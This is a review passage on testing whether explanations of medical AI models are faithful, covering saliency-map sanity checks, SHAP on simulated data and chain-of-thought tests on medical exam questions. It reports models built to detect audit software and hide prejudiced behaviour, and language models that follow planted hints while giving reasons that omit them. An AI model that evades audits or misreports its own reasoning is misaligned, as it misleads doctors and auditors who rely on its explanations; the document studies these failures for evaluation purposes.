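Doctors and officials sometimes have to act before anyone has done these checks. Rajput and colleagues discuss an analysis of 3.8 million people in which dog owners were 24% less likely to die during follow-up. The analysis didn't adjust for confounders, and healthier people may be more likely to keep dogs. Anyone building a tool to help people choose between ways of improving their health must still decide whether to include dog ownership. Rajput and colleagues argue that the decision depends on whether it would be worse to act on a false cause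 or ignore a real one, and that researchers shouldn't make it on the patient's behalf. Leaving the choice to the patient is reasonable for dog ownership, because a dog is good company even if it doesn't prolong life. It is harder to defend for the infection drug, because a patient who trusted the raw figures would give up a treatment that cuts her risk by a quarter.

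## Tests of attributions on models whose workings are known

A clinical trial cannot show whether poor kidney function really added 3 points to a patient's score, because that depends on how the model works. For most opaque models, nobody knows the correct attribution. Researchers therefore build a model that works in a known way, or damage an existing model so that the right explanation has to change, and then examine the attribution method's output. For instance, a developer could write a program that gives every patient a risk of 10% plus 5 points for each earlier admission. If a method attributes some of those points to a patient's kidney result, it is wrong, because the program never used that result.

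### Randomising a network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known test of this kind. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognise anything, so a saliency map that shows what it had learned to look for should change. If the map stays the same, it can't have depended on the training.

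Adebayo and colleagues randomised a widely used network that recognises objects in photographs, working in 17 stages from the layers nearest the output. After each stage they redrew the saliency maps and measured how closely they matched the originals. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, failed the test because its maps stayed nearly the same however much of the network was randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

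Integrated gradients maps of a bird photograph still showed the bird's outline after several stages of randomising the model's weights. But so many scores had changed sign that the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included. The method multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map even when the slopes are noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out that multiplication and found that the maps did respond to the weights, although their behaviour depended on the randomisation method.

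Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A radiologist who saw a crisp outline of a lung lesion could easily take it as proof that the network had found the lesion, even though an edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

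The second test used new networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels, scoring above 95% on the training images but no better than chance on others. If a map of a CT scan looked the same after a network was retrained on random diagnoses, it would explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses. The maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed again, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

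Both tests can rule out a method, but passing them is only weak evidence in its favor. A map that was brightest where the evidence for the network's output was weakest would still pass, because it would change when the weights did. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies the check to time series such as sensor readings, cites a demonstration by Yona and Greenfeld that the outcome also depends on the data, so the check can't by itself settle which method is better. In an image of a white digit on a black background, for example, any map has little to highlight except the digit.

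### The same check on medical images

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), a team that included Adebayo, applied the test to radiology in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used two large public collections of images, one of them X-rays of collapsed lungs. They held that a saliency map should be sensitive to the model's weights, show where the abnormality is, and stay similar when developers retrain the same kind of network or switch to another kind. They concluded that saliency maps need additional scrutiny in medical imaging, and that a hospital that wants to know where an abnormality is should use a model trained to locate or outline it.

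That advice is sound, but the last two requirements do not test faithfulness. Two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, one from a shadow in the lung and the other from a mark on the film, and faithful maps of those networks should then differ.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered the chest X-rays instead of the weights. In a commercial prototype, they could lower the AUROC (the same ranking measure as the AUC) by 8.6% without affecting the saliency map. Experts trying to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. Neither the X-ray nor the map would therefore have given a radiologist much warning that the model's answers had got worse.

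Newer networks and attribution methods need their own tests. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a veterinary study from 2026, tested LeGrad, a method for drawing attribution maps from transformers, the type of network behind most recent language models and many image models. Randomising only the last block changed the predicted disease in between a third and two-thirds of the images, but the maps' correlation with the originals stayed above 0.93. Randomising the whole network did change the maps, so a developer who ran only that test would have passed a method that barely responds to changes in the last block.

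### Scoring X-ray maps against radiologists

Many studies check attributions against outlines drawn by doctors. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on networks that detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, or a support device like a pacemaker. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference answer, and a separate group outlined the same findings to show how well human experts would do.

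The researchers scored the maps in two ways. They turned each map into an outline and calculated its overlap with the true one:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside either outline}}$$

They also recorded a hit whenever the brightest point of the map fell inside the true outline. This is easier to achieve. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, a map scored a hit with an overlap of only 0.078.

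Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods but was generally worse than the second group of radiologists. In the preprint, its hit rate was significantly lower for seven of the ten findings and 29.4% lower on average. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Its overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions. It was 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung, perhaps because the edges are vague and radiologists draw them differently.

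The network detected support devices accurately, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may partly explain this, since a thin tube can be narrower than one cell. But the network may also have relied on something other than the device. For example, patients with tubes may often be too ill to leave their beds, and the portable machines used for them may print a label in the corner of the film. If the network had learned to detect tubes from that label, a faithful map would highlight the label and score zero, while a method that traced every tube without using the network would get full marks.

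Agreement with radiologists therefore measures plausibility, and faithfulness needs a different test. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the network or the saliency method could cause a poor score. A more recent benchmark, *Saliency-Bench*, offers annotated datasets and a standard procedure for evaluating maps, but it does not separate plausibility from faithfulness. It evaluates whether a map highlights the regions that influence the prediction, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". When a network relies on a shortcut, a map cannot both highlight the regions that influence the prediction and match human reasoning.

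### Removing the highlighted pixels

Researchers can also test a map without a doctor's outline. In a deletion test, they cover the most highlighted pixels first and measure how fast the network's score falls. In an insertion test, they start with an image without detail, restore those pixels first, and measure how fast the score rises. If the map is faithful, the score should change quickly in both tests.

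*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a 2024 paper, ran a version of the insertion test on chest X-rays. It plotted the network's score against the share of the image restored and summarised each curve as a number, with higher values for faster rises. It also restored pixels at random for comparison:

| How the researchers chose the pixels | Score |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 |
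| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| At random | 0.683 |
| Integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.639 |
| XRAI (scores whole regions) | 0.610 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.493 |
| Score-CAM | 0.491 |

Five of the seven methods did worse than randomly chosen pixels, including Grad-CAM, which had best matched the radiologists' outlines. The pixels Grad-CAM highlighted may not have driven the output. Or the test may be at fault, because a half-restored X-ray is unlike anything the network saw in training. SHAP has a similar problem when it fills in missing inputs independently and creates impossible patients. Random pixels show a little of the whole chest, which may be enough for the network to guess correctly.

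The researchers blamed the test because its ranking conflicted with a related measure and with their own visual judgement of which maps were more focused. The conflict with the related measure is some reason to doubt the test, but their visual judgement is not, because guided backpropagation produces focused, convincing maps even from a random network.

Some developers now run several checks together. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, from October 2026, applied four to all 47 of its test patients rather than to a few selected examples. It compared the share of the attribution that fell inside the lesion with the lesion's share of the image, ran deletion and insertion tests, and randomised the weights. The attribution was more diffuse in patients whose lesions the model outlined badly, though the correlation was modest (0.405). The researchers treat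 these results as evidence that the model and its explanations are consistent with each other, not that the maps pick out clinically meaningful structures.

### Simulated childhoods with known rules

When the data are records rather than images, researchers can simulate patients and set the rule that determines who becomes ill. Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) simulated 100,000 children from birth to their 16th birthday in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, using patterns from a large Danish cohort. Each child had three fixed characteristics, such as the mother's age, and yearly counts of three kinds of adversity: losses, low socioeconomic status (SES) and problems in family dynamics.

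The team wrote 12 rules for who would develop a disease. One of the simplest required at least one loss in the first two years of life. A more complex one required a family problem before the first loss and excluded children who had also had SES events. Under most rules, only a few per cent of the children became ill. To imitate messy records, the team relabelled a tenth of the sick children in the training data as healthy, and an equal number of healthy children as sick. They then fitted six models to each rule and computed SHAP values.

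When the rule gave earlier losses more weight, a reader could work it out from the SHAP charts. With a basic rule about the order of events, charts for the whole population did not show the order, but the values for individual children generally reflected it. With the harder rule about order, the explanations became inaccurate. One neural network predicted the disease with a score of 99.98% on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, yet its SHAP values for one sick child counted every family problem as lowering the risk. A health official who trusted those values might conclude that family problems protect children. Several other models gave SES events values close to zero, although these events cancelled the disease.

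Coupland and colleagues compared the SHAP values with the rule that generated the data, which may differ from what each network computed. Some of the mismatch would appear even with a perfect model and exact arithmetic. For example, they object that the SHAP values for one model gave credit to several family problems when only the first belongs to the rule. Exact Shapley values for the rule itself can also credit more than one problem. When a child with family problems at ages 3 and 5 and a loss at 8 is compared with a child who has had no adversity, either problem together with the loss would satisfy the rule, so the loss gets two-thirds of the credit and each problem gets one-sixth.

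The negative values are harder to justify, because under this rule an extra family problem can never turn a sick child into a healthy one. Either the network had learned something else that happened to give the right answers, or the software had estimated the SHAP values badly. The experiment can't show which. To find out, the researchers would have to add and remove events in the network's inputs and record its output.

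A method's failure on data this simple is a reason to doubt it on real registers, which have many more variables, measurement errors and unrecorded causes. Success would have been weaker evidence about its performance on registers, because a method can handle three kinds of event and still fail on three hundred correlated ones.

### Models built to deceive the explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) asked in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* whether a dishonest developer could hide a prejudiced model from an auditor. LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial cases that often look different from real people. A model that can detect the difference can give prejudiced answers about real people and harmless ones when the explanation software runs it.

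The team tried this on data about criminal defendants, crime rates in communities, and loan applicants, but not on health data. The original model in each case used only one input, either race or sex. After the disguise, LIME ranked an unrelated input as the most important for every test case in the two crime datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise removed race or sex from first place in 84% to 100% of cases when it used one unrelated input as a decoy, and in about 70% when it used two. The versions built to fool SHAP also gave the same answer as the original model in only 75% to 91% of cases, while those built to fool LIME always did.

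The method isn't specific to courts or banks, so a supplier could in principle use it with a hospital model. An auditor can catch this particular trick simply by comparing the model's scores for similar real patients from different groups, because a model has to score real people differently to discriminate against them. *SHLIME* (2025) instead tries to make the explanation methods resistant. Saliency maps can also be manipulated. Slack and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and others, who could make the maps show almost anything by changing images imperceptibly.

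### When methods disagree about the same patient

Most hospital models have no planted rule, so developers often compare explanations with each other. Suppose two methods rank the inputs to the heart-failure patient's score as follows:

| Input | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier admissions | 1 | 2 |
| Diuretic dose | 2 | 4 |
| Kidney function | 3 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | 4 | 5 |
| Age | 5 | 3 |

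One measure is the overlap between the top few inputs. Here the methods share two of their top three, or 67%. Another is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses the whole list:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between an input's two ranks, and $n$ is the number of inputs. The squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A developer could truthfully report either figure, and the 67% sounds much better. Neither measures whether the methods agree on the sign of each input's attribution, which a doctor may care about most.

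Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and others compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Methods can disagree this much without most of them being wrong. For the infection drug, two ways of filling in missing inputs gave attributions with opposite signs because they measured different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that which explanation counts as correct usually depends on which axioms someone prefers, and they want researchers to state their reference patients and other choices alongside every attribution.

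This is too lenient when an auditor has a definite question, such as whether the model uses ethnicity. She can query the model directly or pick a method that suits the question. She shouldn't choose the explanation that looks most sensible, because that selects for plausibility rather than accuracy.

Agreement between methods does not prove that their explanations are correct. An edge detector and guided backpropagation produce similar pictures, but neither depends on what the network has learned. Stability tests have the same limitation. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, propose repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the patients, and failing a model if its most influential inputs change rank substantially or switch between raising and lowering the risk. This would catch explanations that rest on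 chance patterns in the data, but not errors that the method repeats on every resample.

A hospital can establish at least one thing a model relies on by planting a signal in its own data. Its developers could train a copy of the discharge model on records in which an extra admission form appears mostly for patients who later came back, then add and remove the form to confirm that the copy relies on it. This tests an explanation method on a model as complicated as the one in use, and the method fails if its explanations leave out the form. A method that passes has detected one strong signal, but it may still misreport how kidney function and a drug dose act together. Even if it reports everything correctly, a doctor who reads "admission form, plus 9 points" has to work out that the form gives her no information about her patient's heart.

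## Tests of whether language models report their real reasons in medical questions

A doctor can ask a language model for its reasons and get an answer in plain prose. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Many give step-by-step reasoning, which researchers call a chain-of-thought explanation, alongside an answer.

SHAP values are measurements of a model, but a language model's written reasons are output from the same network that gave the answer. Nothing in the process checks those reasons against the calculation behind the answer. A model trained on textbooks and case reports can write a sound medical argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

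*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the way the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the network worked like a lookup table, for example by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while others did the addition. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

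A model's written reasons can affect its answer only if it writes them first, because they then become part of the text from which it predicts the answer. Medical researchers often assume that reasons written first do affect the answer. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 14 of the 35 about medicine had a method or safety argument that would fail if the written reasoning didn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

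### Removing the evidence that a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In one question, a six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles full of microbes. The right answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease.

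In the ablation test, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and copied a phrase from the question to support each one. The researchers replaced one phrase at a time with a marker for missing text and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed. The test therefore removes the evidence behind a step rather than the step itself. In the hint test, they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and searched the explanations for phrases that acknowledged the hint.

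| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, unchanged questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Right answers after a removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that spoiled a right answer | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that corrected a wrong answer | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Wrong hints followed | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong hints acknowledged | 0% | 51% | 0% |

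Only about one removal in ten changed the answer, and Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the cited steps often did not drive the predictions. But removing one phrase at a time can't show whether the model ignored that phrase or used it alongside other evidence that was enough for the same answer. If the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections" is removed from the boy's case, the next sentence still includes his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. The silver hair and the blood cells might each be enough for the diagnosis. Removing only one would then leave the answer unchanged, even if the model used both. Removing several phrases together would help to separate these possibilities.

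The researchers also note that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and take this as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. The comparison is misleading because the models gave so few wrong answers. For ChatGPT-5, removals spoiled 5% of 92 right answers, or about 4.6 per 100 questions, and corrected 31% of 8 wrong ones, or about 2.5. On balance, the removals did harm. (For Claude, the paper's text gives a fall in accuracy of one point, but its table gives eight, which is what the other rates imply.)

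The hint test is more convincing because the researchers know what changed the answer. Wrong hints cut accuracy to 26% for ChatGPT-5, 20% for Claude and 13% for Gemini. Gemini's explanations gave medical reasons for the hinted answer and did not mention the hint. Claude acknowledged about half of the wrong hints, but it followed those as often as the ones it did not mention. In a hospital, the hint could be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter. The hints in the test were more direct, however, and a model built to follow instructions may treat "the correct answer is B" as reliable information from the examiner.

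In a third test, Afolabi and colleagues tried to bias the models toward one answer position. They showed each model three solved examples in which the right answer was always B, then a question whose right answer was not B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Turpin and others in which a similar pattern cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. A weakness in one generation of models may therefore be absent from the next, and newer versions have since replaced all three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested.

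Five doctors and ten lay people also rated the models' replies to 30 questions from a medical forum. The doctors rated ChatGPT-5 as more accurate than the other two models, while the lay people rated all three favourably and similarly. Ratings don't show whether explanations improve decisions, so researchers have also run a randomised trial of chain-of-thought explanations with radiologists.

### Accuracy, consistency and agreement

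A doctor might hope that a model's reasons are real if its answer is right, if it gives the same answer every time, or if other models agree. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, checked this with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed the mention of one concept from the question, asked again, and calculated

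$$\text{causal faithfulness score}=\frac{\text{cited concepts whose removal changed the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

The average was 23.3%. It was lower for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), and it fell as a model's answers became more consistent over ten repeats. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Bolla and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and consensus are misleading signs of faithfulness.

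But unstable answers could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a model answers A on 60% of runs and B on 40%, regardless of what is removed from the question. Two runs will differ 48% of the time, so the model would score about 48%. A model that always answers A would score zero. Consistent answers would therefore score low regardless of how faithful their explanations were, and correct answers would too if models are surer of them.

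The best check would be to rerun the unchanged question and subtract the changes that happen anyway. Bolla and colleagues report no such comparison for this score, but another of their tests provides a rough one. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each question while keeping every clinical detail:

| Model | Right answers | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
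|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept did. For DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, removing a concept changed more than twice as many answers as rewording did, which suggests that some of the cited concepts mattered. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters more of the text than removal does.

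The paper is also unclear in places about how the researchers removed concepts. In its worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome counts as one of the causal concepts. But the model inferred this diagnosis, and it doesn't appear in the paper's summary of the question, so it isn't obvious what the researchers removed.

The low overlap between different models' lists, 8.8%, is unremarkable because one model's own lists shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts when the researchers asked it the same question repeatedly. The models may have cited different evidence or described the same evidence in different words. Still, the study gives doctors no reason to treat a correct answer as proof of the reasons given with it.

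### Changing the facts of the case

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, examined models' reasoning as well as their answers. They changed a clinical detail in a question, such as "mild" to "severe" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever", and checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the change. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

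Across 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could inspect, neither the reasoning nor the answer responded to 72.9% of these changes. The reasoning mentioned the new detail in 10.5% of cases. In the remaining 17% or so, the answer changed but the reasoning never mentioned the detail. Two doctors reviewed 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the same answer isn't necessarily a mistake. But if a question is changed so that the patient has no fever, faithful reasoning should at least not describe the patient as having one.

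Xu and colleagues also deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning and had the models continue from there. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. This is some evidence that the answers didn't depend on the written steps, although the models still had the original question and could have solved it afresh. Nine of the models did about as well, in the median case, without any written reasoning.

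The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which must also misdescribe what did drive the answer. Most of the models tested were small, and the researchers could not inspect the reasoning of the three commercial ones.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, consider faithfulness the weakest area in the evaluation of clinical reasoning. They found only one clinical study that tested whether the stated reasons caused the answer. At least three such studies exist, by Afolabi, Bolla, Xu and their colleagues, but all use multiple-choice questions. A model may need little reasoning to answer these, especially if it saw them in training. Results could differ for long patient records, in which a later entry can overturn an earlier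 one.

### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard for a faithful explanation. The explanation's steps must matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning rather than on a hidden factor, and the explanation must include all the critical causes. They also want the steps to be logically sound, though they accept that a model can faithfully report bad reasoning. Much of their evidence comes from hint tests. In one by Chen and others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

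In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of the paper, arguing that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network does many calculations at once, so any short explanation has to leave some out. They first repeated the hint test with three small models on general-knowledge and science questions, using hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". The test labelled at least 80% of the explanations unfaithful. They then applied other tests to these explanations.

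In one, they replaced the whole explanation with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one of them, so those models had been using the reasoning even though it never mentioned the hint. Another test, causal mediation analysis, measures how much of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning:

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

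Here $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over the questions. The original question is $x$, and $c$ is the reasoning the model wrote for it. The question with the hint added is $x_h$, and $c_h$ is the reasoning the model wrote for that version. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. If that rises to 35% when researchers paste in the reasoning written under the hint but leave out the hint, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions.

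This is good evidence that a model's written reasoning sometimes affects its answer, but that doesn't make the reasoning a good explanation. Suppose a referral letter leads the reasoning towards pneumonia, and the reasoning then leads the model to answer pneumonia. Every step may have affected the answer, but the doctor still wouldn't learn that the letter started it, which may be what she most needs to know.

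Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4b. They take the increase with more samples as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. But the chance of at least one mention can't fall as the number of samples grows. A model that mentioned the hint in just 13% of its explanations would reach 89% after 16 samples, while a doctor usually reads only one explanation.

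More samples barely helped the small models when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an answer. Zaman and Srivastava reasonably argue that this difference between hints is informative. It is also discouraging for medicine, because a shortcut such as a mark on an X-ray resembles a black square more than it resembles a professor's opinion. The automated judge used to detect mentions of a hint found only 31% of them, but the results of the other tests held when the researchers kept only explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

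Experiments can settle whether a model uses its written steps, but not what "faithful" should mean, which is part of this dispute. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a sum in which a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more. The researchers change the written step so that she buys 7 and has 12. If the model continues with 8 apples, it has not used the step, as Barez and colleagues would predict for a decorative explanation. If it continues with 12, the step has determined the result, which favours Zaman and Srivastava. If it points out the mistake and returns to 8, the result supports neither view clearly, because the model has processed the step but taken the number from the question.

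Researchers could test whether explanations omit a cause only for brevity by planting a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, giving the model plenty of space, and asking it to list everything that affected its answer. If it then named the letter, the shorter explanation was probably just incomplete. If it omitted the letter even though the letter still changed its answers, Barez and colleagues' warning would apply. Researchers could also ask doctors to predict the model's answer to an altered case. If the model's stated reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, doctors should predict more accurately with that reasoning than with the original answer alone.

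Test results may depend on the task. Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need its written steps for hard problems, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chain-of-thought explanations are faithful. Both teams recommend testing the reasoning before relying on it as an explanation.

### Reading a model from the inside

Researchers can also ignore the text and examine the network's internal numbers. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates this list, $h$, into a much longer list, $z$, in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds the original from $z$. A common version minimises

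$$\lVert h-(Wz+b)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

where $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the autoencoder learns. The first part penalises mistakes in rebuilding $h$, and the second penalises the use of many entries, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Researchers call each entry of $z$ a feature and hope that it stands for one recognisable concept.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied sparse autoencoders to networks that analyse medical images. Ten features preserved up to 87.8% of the networks' performance on later tasks. This shows that a few features can carry most of the useful information, but it doesn't show what each feature means. A language model named the features. *MedSAE* (2025) also used a language model to name features in another imaging network, and concluded that medical experts still need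 to check them.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that the right label for a feature can depend on the setting. One feature of Google's language model Gemma 2 had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart-valve replacements.

Ahsan and Wallace wanted to know whether Gemma 2 used a patient's race. They ran discharge summaries from Black and white patients through two versions of the model and looked for the features that best predicted race, which only 4.3% of the notes mentioned. The top feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

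They then tested whether the feature affected the output. They gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Artificially raising the feature increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature linked to white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and increased it by 9 in the larger one. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race first. With the first feature raised, they usually wrote that the patient was Black, but none of the reasoning that followed mentioned race.

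The researchers changed the feature and measured the effect, which is stronger validation than a convincing name for the feature. But the test doesn't completely isolate race. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so it may have raised the predicted risk partly through associations with violence.

Switching off the feature reduced bias in a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the feature lowered it to 46%. On more realistic tasks, in which the model assessed risks from a patient's notes, switching off the feature did not reliably reduce the bias.

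## Cases in which explanations exposed a faulty health model

Ahsan and Wallace suspected that a patient's race might affect a language model's answers, so they knew what to look for. Developers often don't know in advance what is wrong with a model, but an explanation might show them a fault that nobody had thought to test for. The best-known example comes from research on pneumonia in the 1990s.

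### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

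The project also tested a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana says the team asked the project's doctors about this rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. The doctors considered asthma such a serious risk for pneumonia patients that hospitals usually admitted those with asthma immediately, often to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

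Suppose hospitals treat 1,000 of these patients in intensive care and 50 die, but 200 would have died at home. A model fitted to the records puts their risk of death at 5%, well below the average of about 11% for pneumonia patients in the project's data. That prediction is accurate as long as such patients keep going to intensive care. If a hospital takes the 5% as a reason to send them home, 150 more die. A doctor deciding on admission needs to know the risk if the patient stays at home, but the model estimates the risk under the care similar patients received. Caruana (2022) therefore calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

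As with the infection drug, accuracy tests would not have exposed the fault, even at another hospital that treated these patients the same way. The fault was discovered because the rule was readable and doctors knew how hospitals treated these patients.

The less accurate rule learner had learned that asthma lowers risk, so the team inferred that the neural networks must have learned this too, although they did not find the rule inside the networks. They could have corrected this, for instance by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried about patterns they hadn't discovered. If pregnant women also received intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but whose weight for asthma the team could change by hand.

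The models in which researchers saw the asthma pattern were readable, although Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the faulty model as a black box. The case is therefore better evidence for interpretable models than for post hoc methods such as SHAP.

### The same patients, twenty years later

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model (one curve per input, plus terms for ten pairs of inputs) to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. It too had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

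A developer can repair this model by deleting the asthma term or by editing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But if hospitals treated nearly all asthma patients intensively, the records can't show how much asthma would raise the risk without that treatment, so doctors would have to estimate it. The repaired model may also look less accurate on old records, because they reflect that treatment. Deleting the asthma column from the data and refitting the model would be less reliable, because wheezing or chronic lung disease, which are also in the records, might take over part of asthma's misleading effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves can change in this way when developers add or remove correlated inputs.

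In the model's curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more intensive care. Caruana and colleagues recommended investigating both effects and probably repairing the model. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Staff had apparently entered zero for any rate they considered normal, and the data contained no rates between 40 and 120.

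Other patterns were harder to judge. Predicted risk jumped at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of insurance could explain the first jump, and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They could not rule out that the model had fitted chance variation, but the curves gave them specific questions to investigate, which an AUC could not have done.

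### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

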